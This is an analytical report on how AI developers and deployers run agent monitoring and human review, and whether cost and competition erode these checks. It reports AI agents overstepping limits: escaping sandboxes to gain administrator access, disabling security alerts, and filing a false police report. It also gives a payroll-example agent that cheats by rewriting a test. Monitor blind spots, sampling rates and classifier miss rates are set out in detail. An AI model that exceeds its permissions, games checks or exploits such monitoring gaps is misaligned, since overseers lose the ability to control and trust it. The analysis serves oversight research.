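A check can also weaken without anyone deciding to cut it. If a company's agents do three times as much work and the same number of people read the alerts, human attention per task falls by two thirds. A monitor also becomes weaker relative to the agents if they improve and it stays the same. So a company has to spend more to keep a check at full strength as its agents spread and improve.

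### OpenAI's internal system

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the current design of its monitoring cascade, which uses activation probes first, then a reviewing model, then investigating agents. The reviewing model gets the same context the monitored agent had when it acted, and looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation.

OpenAI doesn't use the whole cascade everywhere, though. NDTV Profit reports that internal Codex traffic and frontier reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.) The article attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which may mean that they would flag so much of this traffic that filtering it would save little. OpenAI therefore pays for a language model to read some of its riskiest work in full, and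 forgoes the savings that Anthropic got from its filters.

For other traffic, OpenAI also sends a random 5% of unflagged work to the reviewing model, which sets a minimum cost however good the probes become. If having that model read everything would add 20% to the computing bill, the sample alone would add 1%. OpenAI can use the sample to keep estimating how much the probes miss. Out of a million unflagged tasks, the reviewing model reads 50,000. If it finds nothing wrong with them, OpenAI can be about 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged task in 16,000 contains misbehaviour, provided that the reviewing model would have recognised it.

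Coverage depends on how capable the model is. By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI monitored every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship at the time. It also monitored all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model. Monitoring weaker models less is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, as long as the developer correctly judges which models are weak. On 18 November, OpenAI wrote that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. OpenAI may have extended its coverage since October or just described it more broadly.

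Monitoring is less complete when customers are involved. OpenAI monitors external use of the models that cross its critical threshold for cyber capability, but only when the models use tools, and only on some of the routes through which customers reach them. It has also promised some customers not to retain their data, which can limit how much context a monitor has. To remove that limit, OpenAI would have to break its promise or persuade those customers to change their terms, so spending more on computing wouldn't solve the problem.

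In OpenAI's results, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught more than those built on Terra and Luna, but Diario TI notes that the company doesn't publish detection rates. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much protection OpenAI would lose by switching to a cheaper monitor, and they probably wouldn't notice if it did. OpenAI's work on optimising the prompt for Sol suggests that it relies on Sol in practice. If so, it is already monitoring Astra with a less capable model.

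### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has given two rather different accounts of its internal monitoring. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, deals separately with asynchronous monitoring and with measures that can block an action, such as sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of proposed code changes. A comparison of the three developers by Diario TI (2026) summarises the asynchronous part as it stood on 15 July. Automated monitors read transcripts of internal use after the event, using weaker models than the ones they check. A separate monitor looks through training data for reward hacking. Anthropic says it doesn't train its models against this monitor, presumably because they might then learn to hide the behaviour.

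Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens where its monitors can read it, but it doesn't give a percentage. It reviews some traffic only by sampling 0.2% of transcripts, or one in 500, which can show whether a common problem is getting worse but is nearly useless for catching a rare one. An incident that leaves a single transcript will almost certainly go unread. If it leaves 50, the chance that at least one is read is still only about 10%, and it would take nearly 350 to make the odds even.

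The second account describes a much tighter check. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of how well a developer oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the first figures. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked all their actions before they took effect, usually within seconds. It blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000.

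Those figures allow a rough estimate of the delay, assuming one check per decision and a steady number of agents. If 30,000 agents made a billion decisions in 31 days, each agent made one about every 80 seconds, so a three-second check would slow the work by about 4%. In the payroll example, the same check slowed the job by 25% because that agent acted every 12 seconds. Synchronous monitoring slows an agent proportionally less when the agent spends longer thinking or running programs between actions, so Anthropic may be able to check everything in advance without slowing its research much.

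A separate offline system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only around 50 of the highest-priority cases. At ten minutes each, those 50 cases take one person a little over eight hours. Reading all 100,000 would take about 600 of the reviewers in the earlier staffing example, so some automated sorting is unavoidable. If 50 is how many cases deserve a person's time, the number should rise with the number of agents. But if it is how many cases the available staff can read, people will review a smaller share of the traffic as it grows, even if Anthropic never decides to reduce human review.

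The 100% and 0.2% figures are consistent because the first applies to the busiest of Anthropic's internal platforms in August and the second to part of its traffic up to mid-July, including cybersecurity evaluations. Readers can easily mistake one platform's coverage for the whole company's.

Google DeepMind has published less about what it runs. DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap proposes to measure monitoring by coverage, ability to detect problems, and response time, according to Diario TI. If DeepMind published those measures regularly, they would reveal three of the four ways a check can shrink, though a drop in human attention would show up only indirectly, as slower responses. DeepMind has said that part of the plan is already in use, but not which part, and Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's system.

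### Where checks were cut, missing or broken

The best-known reports of cuts concern OpenAI and are older than these systems. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new superalignment team, which had four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that it had never received the promised share. Although the promise was for alignment research, not monitoring, the case shows how easily a company can fail to deliver a fixed share of computing power when nobody outside can measure it.

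In the other report, from April 2025, the Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days for safety tests before a release, when it had previously allowed months. The newspaper linked this to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, because an automated suite can finish in hours what used to take a team weeks. But people still need time to look for failures that nobody has thought of yet, and automating the known tests doesn't give them that time. Like Fortune's report, this one relied on unnamed sources, but it is still the most direct evidence that competitive pressure has shortened a check. The check in this case was auditing, not monitoring.

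OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face incident began. The agents ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. After running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Diario TI's account gives no sign that OpenAI had removed the monitors to save money. OpenAI seems to have trusted the sandbox to contain the agents, and it has since concluded that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models.

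Anthropic also did little monitoring of this kind of work. Its models also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and it sampled 0.2% of the traffic that included those incidents. Both developers may have monitored these evaluations lightly because a hacking test asks the model to attack things, so a monitor would raise many alerts about behaviour the test requires, and because the sandbox is supposed to make the attacks harmless. But this left the least monitoring on the work in which models were deliberately trying to break into systems. Competitive pressure may have contributed, since a developer in a hurry has less time to extend monitoring to every kind of work, but the gaps don't prove that it did.

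Developers also lose coverage by mistake. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that filters meant to block exchanges about biological weapons stayed off for eleven months on platforms used by Anthropic's contractors. The fault affected around 50,000 contractors and nearly 133 million exchanges, and it stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. Somebody would have complained the same day if a fault had stopped the contractors from working, but a missing filter doesn't interrupt work, and people trying to misuse the model have no reason to report it.

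Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read all the affected exchanges. It flagged 1,197, all but 62 from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 test transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. So a cheap automated review can fill a gap in monitoring long after the event if someone has kept the transcripts, although too late to prevent anything. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it hasn't yet discovered had become more likely.

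In a smaller case that OpenAI disclosed, a user asked an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the request as covering monitoring notifications too. In a case like that, the monitor could still detect problems, but the people meant to respond wouldn't hear about them.

Detection can also be slow. One of Anthropic's models sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026, and according to Diario TI, which cites The Hacker News, the company discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. By then the police had had ample time to act on the report.

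### What the incidents of 2026 added

OpenAI's monitoring already covered high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning before it expanded in the summer. Help Net Security reports that by 18 August, OpenAI's requirements for monitoring and responding to alerts applied to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. OpenAI also extended the requirements to all use of Astra with tools after determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The wider requirements were meant to cover work like the cybersecurity evaluations that went unmonitored in July.

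OpenAI also paused some of its most valuable work. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research environments and had people try to break out of them. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. On its research clusters, OpenAI suspended all frontier-model work that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored a narrower way to run jobs and assessed them one by one. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still waiting for better-protected environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because it needed that research to end the pause.

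Another pause followed on 20 September, after a model in training reached the internet. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, citing OpenAI's November post, reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The two pauses total 25 days, or about 7% of a year. OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

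These delays probably matter more in a race than the extra 20% of computing that OpenAI's monitoring uses, because a company with enough money can buy more hardware but can't recover lost weeks. OpenAI accepted two such delays in about two months, although a simple version of the race argument implies that a developer with strong rivals won't accept them.

However, a self-interested firm might also have chosen these pauses. The agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so OpenAI was protecting itself as well as others. The incident was also public by then, and carrying on as before could have driven customers away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave another reason in an interview quoted by thezvi. He told the journalist Alex Heath that training had slowed because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". A developer would eventually have to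 fix such a model anyway, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. Under the keep-or-drop rule, the loss that OpenAI itself could avoid had become large and obvious.

One case suggests that OpenAI will accept delays for the sake of caution without an outside scandal. In July, it took an internal model offline to build safeguards after observing problems with the model's behavior in internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *openai shares some alignment problems* quotes an OpenAI employee who welcomed the company's decision to take down a well-loved system for more testing, even though this slowed its progress somewhat. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI had done this but thought it a bad sign that it counted as good news. The case is a better test than the later pauses because OpenAI chose to act on what its own staff had seen and then published it. But it is a single case, and it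 came in the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

Anthropic also responded to incidents. Diario TI reports that on 9 October the company disclosed four types of unintended action by its models in evaluations and internal use, and that it cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after first doing so in only some. Tests without the real internet are less realistic, a drawback that doesn't show up in computing bills, and newer models are better at noticing the difference. OpenAI accepted the same loss of realism in frontier training. It also says safeguards that block actions limit what it can learn about how a model would behave without them.

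Developers have most clearly reversed two of the four ways a check can shrink, by widening coverage and doing some reviews sooner. It is harder to say whether monitors have become stronger relative to the agents, since the agents have improved too. Human attention has grown least. Anthropic passes about 50 flagged transcripts a week to people, and OpenAI, because of false alarms, still doesn't page anyone about its internal Codex traffic. This is to be expected from the earlier cost estimates, because computing for monitors has become much cheaper and skilled reviewers' time hasn't.

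OpenAI didn't claim that these additions were enough. In September it said that the industry wasn't monitoring well enough to keep scaling the technology at pace, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Two weeks later it proposed live monitoring and automatic pausing for frontier training, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports. A company in OpenAI's position has a commercial reason to want this as well as a safety one, because most of the disadvantage of paying for these measures would disappear if its rivals adopted them too.

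### Reading the figures as a trend

Most of these additions came after an incident that became public. The developers may have learned that unmonitored agents are expensive for them, in which case they would probably keep the new checks. Or they may be responding to publicity, in which case they may cut back the checks once attention fades. A few months of expansion are consistent with both explanations. Distinguishing them would require figures that cover a year without such incidents, and no developer publishes a continuous series on what it spends on monitoring.

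OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring overhead is an estimate from August, before OpenAI described the October version of its system. It is a percentage of the computing being monitored, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on monitoring. Monitoring half of OpenAI's computing would add 10% to its total computing and monitoring all of it would add 20%, but the published figure would be 20% either way. A company could therefore halve its spending on monitoring by halving its coverage, and truthfully report that the overhead hadn't changed.

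Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because work that contributed equally to safety and capability was counted as capability work. The figure covers safety work in general, so we can't tell from it how much computing went to monitors, and one week is too short to establish a trend. The share can also move in the opposite direction from the amount. For example, if Anthropic doubled its research computing and increased the safety part by half, the share would fall from 6% to 4.5%.

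Anthropic intends to publish these measures regularly and have embedded outside evaluators monitor them. If it does, outsiders could notice unannounced cuts in the things it measures. The most useful numbers, reported each quarter with unchanged definitions, would be the share of all agent activity that monitors read, the computing power they use, the time until a person looks at a serious alert, and the hours people spend on alerts.

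Outside reviews provide some check on the companies' accounts, but so far they have depended on the companies' cooperation. Reviewers also have to rely on the company's word for some of what happens after their visit. Anthropic could veto or redact the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who report that it made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI under a similar condition and tested the system in place before the expansion. They reported problems, and METR first said that OpenAI had fixed all of them, then corrected this on 29 October. OpenAI now says that it has resolved most of them and is still working on one fix.

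METR's October review of Anthropic's report also concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. If that is right, Anthropic has been relying on a margin of safety that its next models will reduce. *How we measure alignment*, which OpenAI posted after releasing its GPT-6.2 models, similarly warns that the evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next. OpenAI already gives auditor agents considerable computing power, and it plans to make their findings a core part of its case that a model is safe. So the developers would have to keep adding to their checks just to stay as safe as they are now, and they would have to decide on each addition while rivals were releasing new models.

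## Whether businesses that deploy agents keep the checks

A business that deploys an agent pays for its own checks out of its margin on each task, so a modest overhead can take a large share of its profit. Suppose it sells the agent's work for $1.50 a task and the computing costs $1.00. A monitor that costs 20 cents a task adds 20% to the computing cost but cuts the margin by 40%, from 50 cents to 30.

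The deployer also has less information to check, because its provider (the developer whose model it uses) often doesn't show it the model's full chain of thought. In that case, even a deployer with plenty of money can't copy the checks that developers run on their own agents. If a provider's monitoring raises the price or interrupts too much work, the deployer can switch providers. It can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, with no provider monitoring.

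A deployer that runs an open-weight model has to arrange every check itself. OpenAI has made one part of this easier with gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that classifies messages and chats under any written policy the deployer gives it. The deployer still decides whether to run the model and how to act on its results.

The best evidence of what deployers do in practice comes from coding, where software records approvals and reviews.

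### How often users approve without looking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. This synchronous human check uses almost no computing but a lot of the user's attention, and users can switch it off.

In February 2026, Anthropic studied how often Claude Code users approve all of the agent's actions automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users, with roughly 750 sessions, did so in over 40%, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, explains that these rates cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone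 who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day, so part of the rise may reflect the kind of person who uses the tool that heavily. The study also notes that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble, which saves time but only works while somebody is watching. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so some of that fall may be because it needed less correction.

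People who leave permission prompts on approve nearly all of them. Anthropic put the share at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. This doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reports better evidence from an Anthropic experiment, in which 1,053 paid professional testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own systems, but they would have to block far more there for prompts to count as a strong check.

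### Replacing the prompt with a classifier

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second model approves actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, wait for approval from the second model, a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time.

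The classifier has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons in writing, but only about actions the first has flagged. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive tool results or the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to influence its decision. When Anthropic added both to the input, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Leaving them out also made the classifier cheaper to run.

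| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. Anthropic accepted weaker detection in return for fewer interruptions, understandably, since the first stage alone would block eight or nine harmless actions in every hundred. The 17% miss rate is also uncertain because it is based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip the prompts. It considers auto mode arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and doesn't offer it as a substitute for careful human review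 of high-stakes infrastructure.

By August, Anthropic was confident enough to make auto mode the default on three of its plans. In the experiment with the paid testers, auto mode's classifier had blocked 89% of dangerous commands, and the testers let through about eight times as many as it did. The gap may be smaller in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic had flagged, those with manual approval were more than twice as likely as those in auto mode to end in harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested. These are mostly Anthropic's own figures, and the company benefits commercially when customers let its agents run for longer. But Willison (2026), a software developer who interviewed two Anthropic employees, was told that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

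Anthropic also said it would stop charging for the computing the classifier uses, so customers would no longer save money by turning it off. Many customers had already weakened or bypassed the human check. Anthropic replaced it with an automated check that saves them time, and competition is unlikely to make businesses drop a check that makes the product faster to use.

However, this classifier would miss the payroll agent's cheating at step 14. The agent cheats by rewriting a test, and the March design doesn't check edits inside the project folder. Whoever reviews the code afterwards would have to catch it.

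### Code review at a company with a "2×" target

Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Such a target acts like competitive pressure inside the firm, because careful review slows the merges that managers are counting.

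Developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of that. The researchers' main estimate, which removes changes that affected the whole company in a given month, is a gain of 1.46 times. Review changed considerably over the same period:

| Share of pull requests with... | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
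| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and its pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. Together, these figures imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and that 1.7 times as many received a written comment. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

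Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of how much they could read closely. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Close review also got slower. Before the surge, nine in ten pull requests with a written human comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed close human review.

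The company was short of reviewers' time but set no limit on AI spending. Its Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

Quality did not visibly fall as a result. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Either the missing human reviews had not been catching many such errors, or the AI reviewers caught them instead.

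These measures can still miss many problems. More lenient review would itself keep the merge rate up, and developers only undo a change once they notice a problem with it. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out security flaws, rare failures or code that becomes harder to maintain. The measures are especially weak for the payroll example, because the rewritten test passes and nobody has a reason to undo it. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI, so other companies may have gained less output and strained their reviewers less.

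Open-source projects show a similar pattern, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and this share has held steady since early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

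*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the opposite of the pattern for purely human work.

### What OpenAI monitors for its customers

A deployer whose own staff can't keep up may hope that its provider is watching. How far OpenAI's monitoring of its most cyber-capable models protects a customer depends on which API (the interface that connects the customer's software to the model) the customer uses. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* sets out the differences:

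| How the customer connects | What the monitoring does |
|---|---|
| Responses API, with a feature that lets OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation | Reviews the agent's work and can stop the conversation |
| Responses API without such a feature | Reviews the work and can send alerts, but doesn't stop the conversation automatically |
| Chat Completions API | Doesn't cover the request, although other safety checks still apply |

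A programmer may have chosen the interface for reasons unrelated to safety, and switching to another takes engineering time. A deployer could therefore wrongly believe that OpenAI is monitoring its agent.

Even with full coverage, a harmful action may be complete before OpenAI stops the conversation. Deployers also have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, and they can lose work in progress to a false alarm. This gives a busy deployer some reason to prefer an interface without automatic stopping.

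Since OpenAI's reviewers don't routinely see these cases, the deployer has to find someone to investigate the alerts. An alert gives at most a category of concern, with no transcript, so the investigator needs the deployer's logs to work out what happened. If OpenAI has promised a customer zero data retention, the alert may not include even the category.

OpenAI still supplies a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions, which the deployer would struggle to buy elsewhere. But the company tells customers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, so deployers again face the problem of people who approve nearly everything.

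### The case for shared infrastructure

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that deployers lack the common tools and standards that would make monitoring affordable. Cybersecurity had decades to develop these, but agents' ability to act is growing much faster. The share of agents' tools that take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Even large companies have trouble keeping up. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

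They first recommend that each business match its monitoring to risk, which it can do alone. An agent that checks loan applications for compliance needs much more monitoring than one that summarises meetings. At present, they write, businesses decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

They also want a shared format for agents' records, covering which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with built-in privacy rules. The economic case is strong because much of the cost of monitoring is fixed. Suppose a monitoring system costs $300,000 a year to build and maintain. A deployer with 100,000 tasks a year would pay $3 per task, but twenty such deployers sharing the system would pay 15 cents each. They can share it only if it can read all their records. With a common format, a deployer could also keep its monitor when it changes providers, so it could switch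 to a cheaper model without losing the checks.

A shared system would do less to reduce staff costs. Cybersecurity already has common tools, yet Srikumar and Nguyen report that its analysts face thousands of alerts a day and that 71% of those working in security operations centres experience burnout. Someone also has to create the format, and any one firm would rather let others pay for that.

### Do regulated customers reward checks?

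Banks and hospitals answer to regulators and face lawsuits when things go wrong. One reply to the worry that competition will lead developers to drop checks is that these businesses will therefore demand them and buy from providers that supply them.

Anthropic's introduction of auto mode gives some support for this. Anthropic left the feature optional for Enterprise customers at first so that their administrators could evaluate it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it promised to email those administrators before changing the default. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still started with manual approval.

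Customers can also compare some safeguards across providers. Help Net Security reports that the testing firm Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode. The test didn't include every safeguard the two companies offer, but a bank could use results like these to choose a supplier.

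It is less clear that regulated customers reward the checks that work best. Manual approval is easy to show to an inspector, yet in Anthropic's experiment it caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. If health companies insist on it because it looks like human oversight, they may be paying for the weaker check. (The HIPAA setting could have another explanation, such as limits on which systems may process patients' data.)

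Privacy demands can also work against monitoring. Customers with confidential records have good reason to want zero data retention, which leaves OpenAI's monitor less data to review and makes its alerts less informative. Banking and healthcare are also the industries that Srikumar and Nguyen name as putting agents into critical functions without adequate monitoring, so regulation has evidently not been enough to make every customer demand adequate monitoring.

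Regulated customers seem able to delay the removal of a check they can see. The reply would have stronger support if a bank asked providers for their monitors' coverage and detection rates, and paid more for the better service. Providers would find it hard to compete for such a customer while they keep their detection rates private, as OpenAI does.

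## Promises, laws and outside inspection as ways to keep the checks

One strict customer can't make every provider keep its checks, but a rule that binds all of them might. In the earlier example, two firms both dropped a monitor with a 20% overhead because a firm that ran it alone would have lost business to the other. Each then made $850,000 a month. If a rule required both to keep the monitor, each would make $900,000 a month. They would still pay for the monitor, but neither would lose customers to the other by running it.

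This only works if somebody can catch a firm that breaks the rule. While its rival obeys, a firm that secretly drops the monitor gains $30,000 a month, so it has a reason to cheat unless:

chance of getting caught × penalty > gain from cheating

The penalty has to exceed $600,000 if inspectors have a 5% chance of catching the firm in a given month, but only $60,000 if the chance is 50%. Testing the finished product does little to raise that chance. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. Inspectors need access inside the company to check those procedures.

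The rule also has to cover every serious rival. Suppose a third firm, which the rule doesn't cover, runs no monitor and takes $80,000 of business a month from each of the other two. Each of them then makes $820,000, less than the $850,000 it would make if nobody ran the monitor, so both would have good reason to lobby against the rule.

A common rule can also burden small developers more than large ones, as when it requires an audit with a fixed price. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, suggested that calls for stricter safety could help the leading companies keep their lead by letting them set the standards for others. That is a reasonable worry about who writes the rule, but it doesn't make the rule unnecessary where a check is expensive. The two firms in the example keep the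 monitor without a rule when the overhead is 1%.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, the voluntary policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. Before doing so, it would have to:

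- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- still keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The argument for the provision is presumably that a safeguard loses much of its value if people who want to misuse a model can switch to a rival's model that has none, while the careful firm still pays for it.

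Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism, and Rodriguez sees it as competitive pressure written into a company's own rules. The condition about overall risk is probably the weakest. Suppose a rival's unprotected system creates a 2% yearly chance of a severe attack. If OpenAI's system would mostly help the same attackers, relaxing its safeguards might raise the chance to only 2.1%. OpenAI could call that increase insignificant, even though its system would have created nearly as much risk on its own if the rival's didn't exist.

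This reasoning doesn't apply to a developer's monitoring of its own agents. The risks from each company's agents are largely independent, so a second careless company almost doubles the total risk. A rival's carelessness therefore doesn't justify a developer's own, and OpenAI would find it much harder to meet the condition it set for itself.

The last condition stops OpenAI from lowering its standards all the way to a rival's, but the least careful developer still determines how far the others may relax theirs. Another critic concludes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because it doesn't say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

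*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* (Free Press Journal) reported that the company was strengthening its monitoring throughout development and introducing safeguards earlier. OpenAI was therefore raising its requirements at that point, whereas the competitor provision allows it to lower them.

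Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It committed instead to publishing safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

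The argument is coherent, but the resulting promise applies mainly when it is easy to keep. A company with a comfortable lead can wait without much risk of losing it, as the race models also suggest. A company with a rival close behind faces the most pressure to skimp on checks, yet the new policy requires less of it than the old one did. Outsiders can at least examine the risk reports.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later argued against relying on such policies, nine months after the company had weakened one of its own voluntary commitments. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his view that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public.

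But Amodei (2026) also thinks competition can raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in, which would mislead other companies about its importance. The approach also works only for practices recruits have heard of, and they are unlikely to know a monitor's coverage before they join or to hear that it has fallen.

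### What the laws require

A law can require a company to run a check, or only to disclose which checks it runs. Most rules that apply to frontier developers are closer to disclosure requirements.

| Rule | What a developer has to do | Does it require the check itself? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate its most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | It requires testing, but doesn't prescribe how to monitor agents |
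| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Only the checks that the developer has put in its framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Have an audit every year from 2028 | It requires auditing |
| White House accord | Have internal controls and an outside auditor | Auditing, but only as a promise |

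The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $50 billion is $1.5 billion. Even with a 5% chance of getting caught, that company's expected penalty could be as high as $75 million, which is enough to make most monitors worth keeping.

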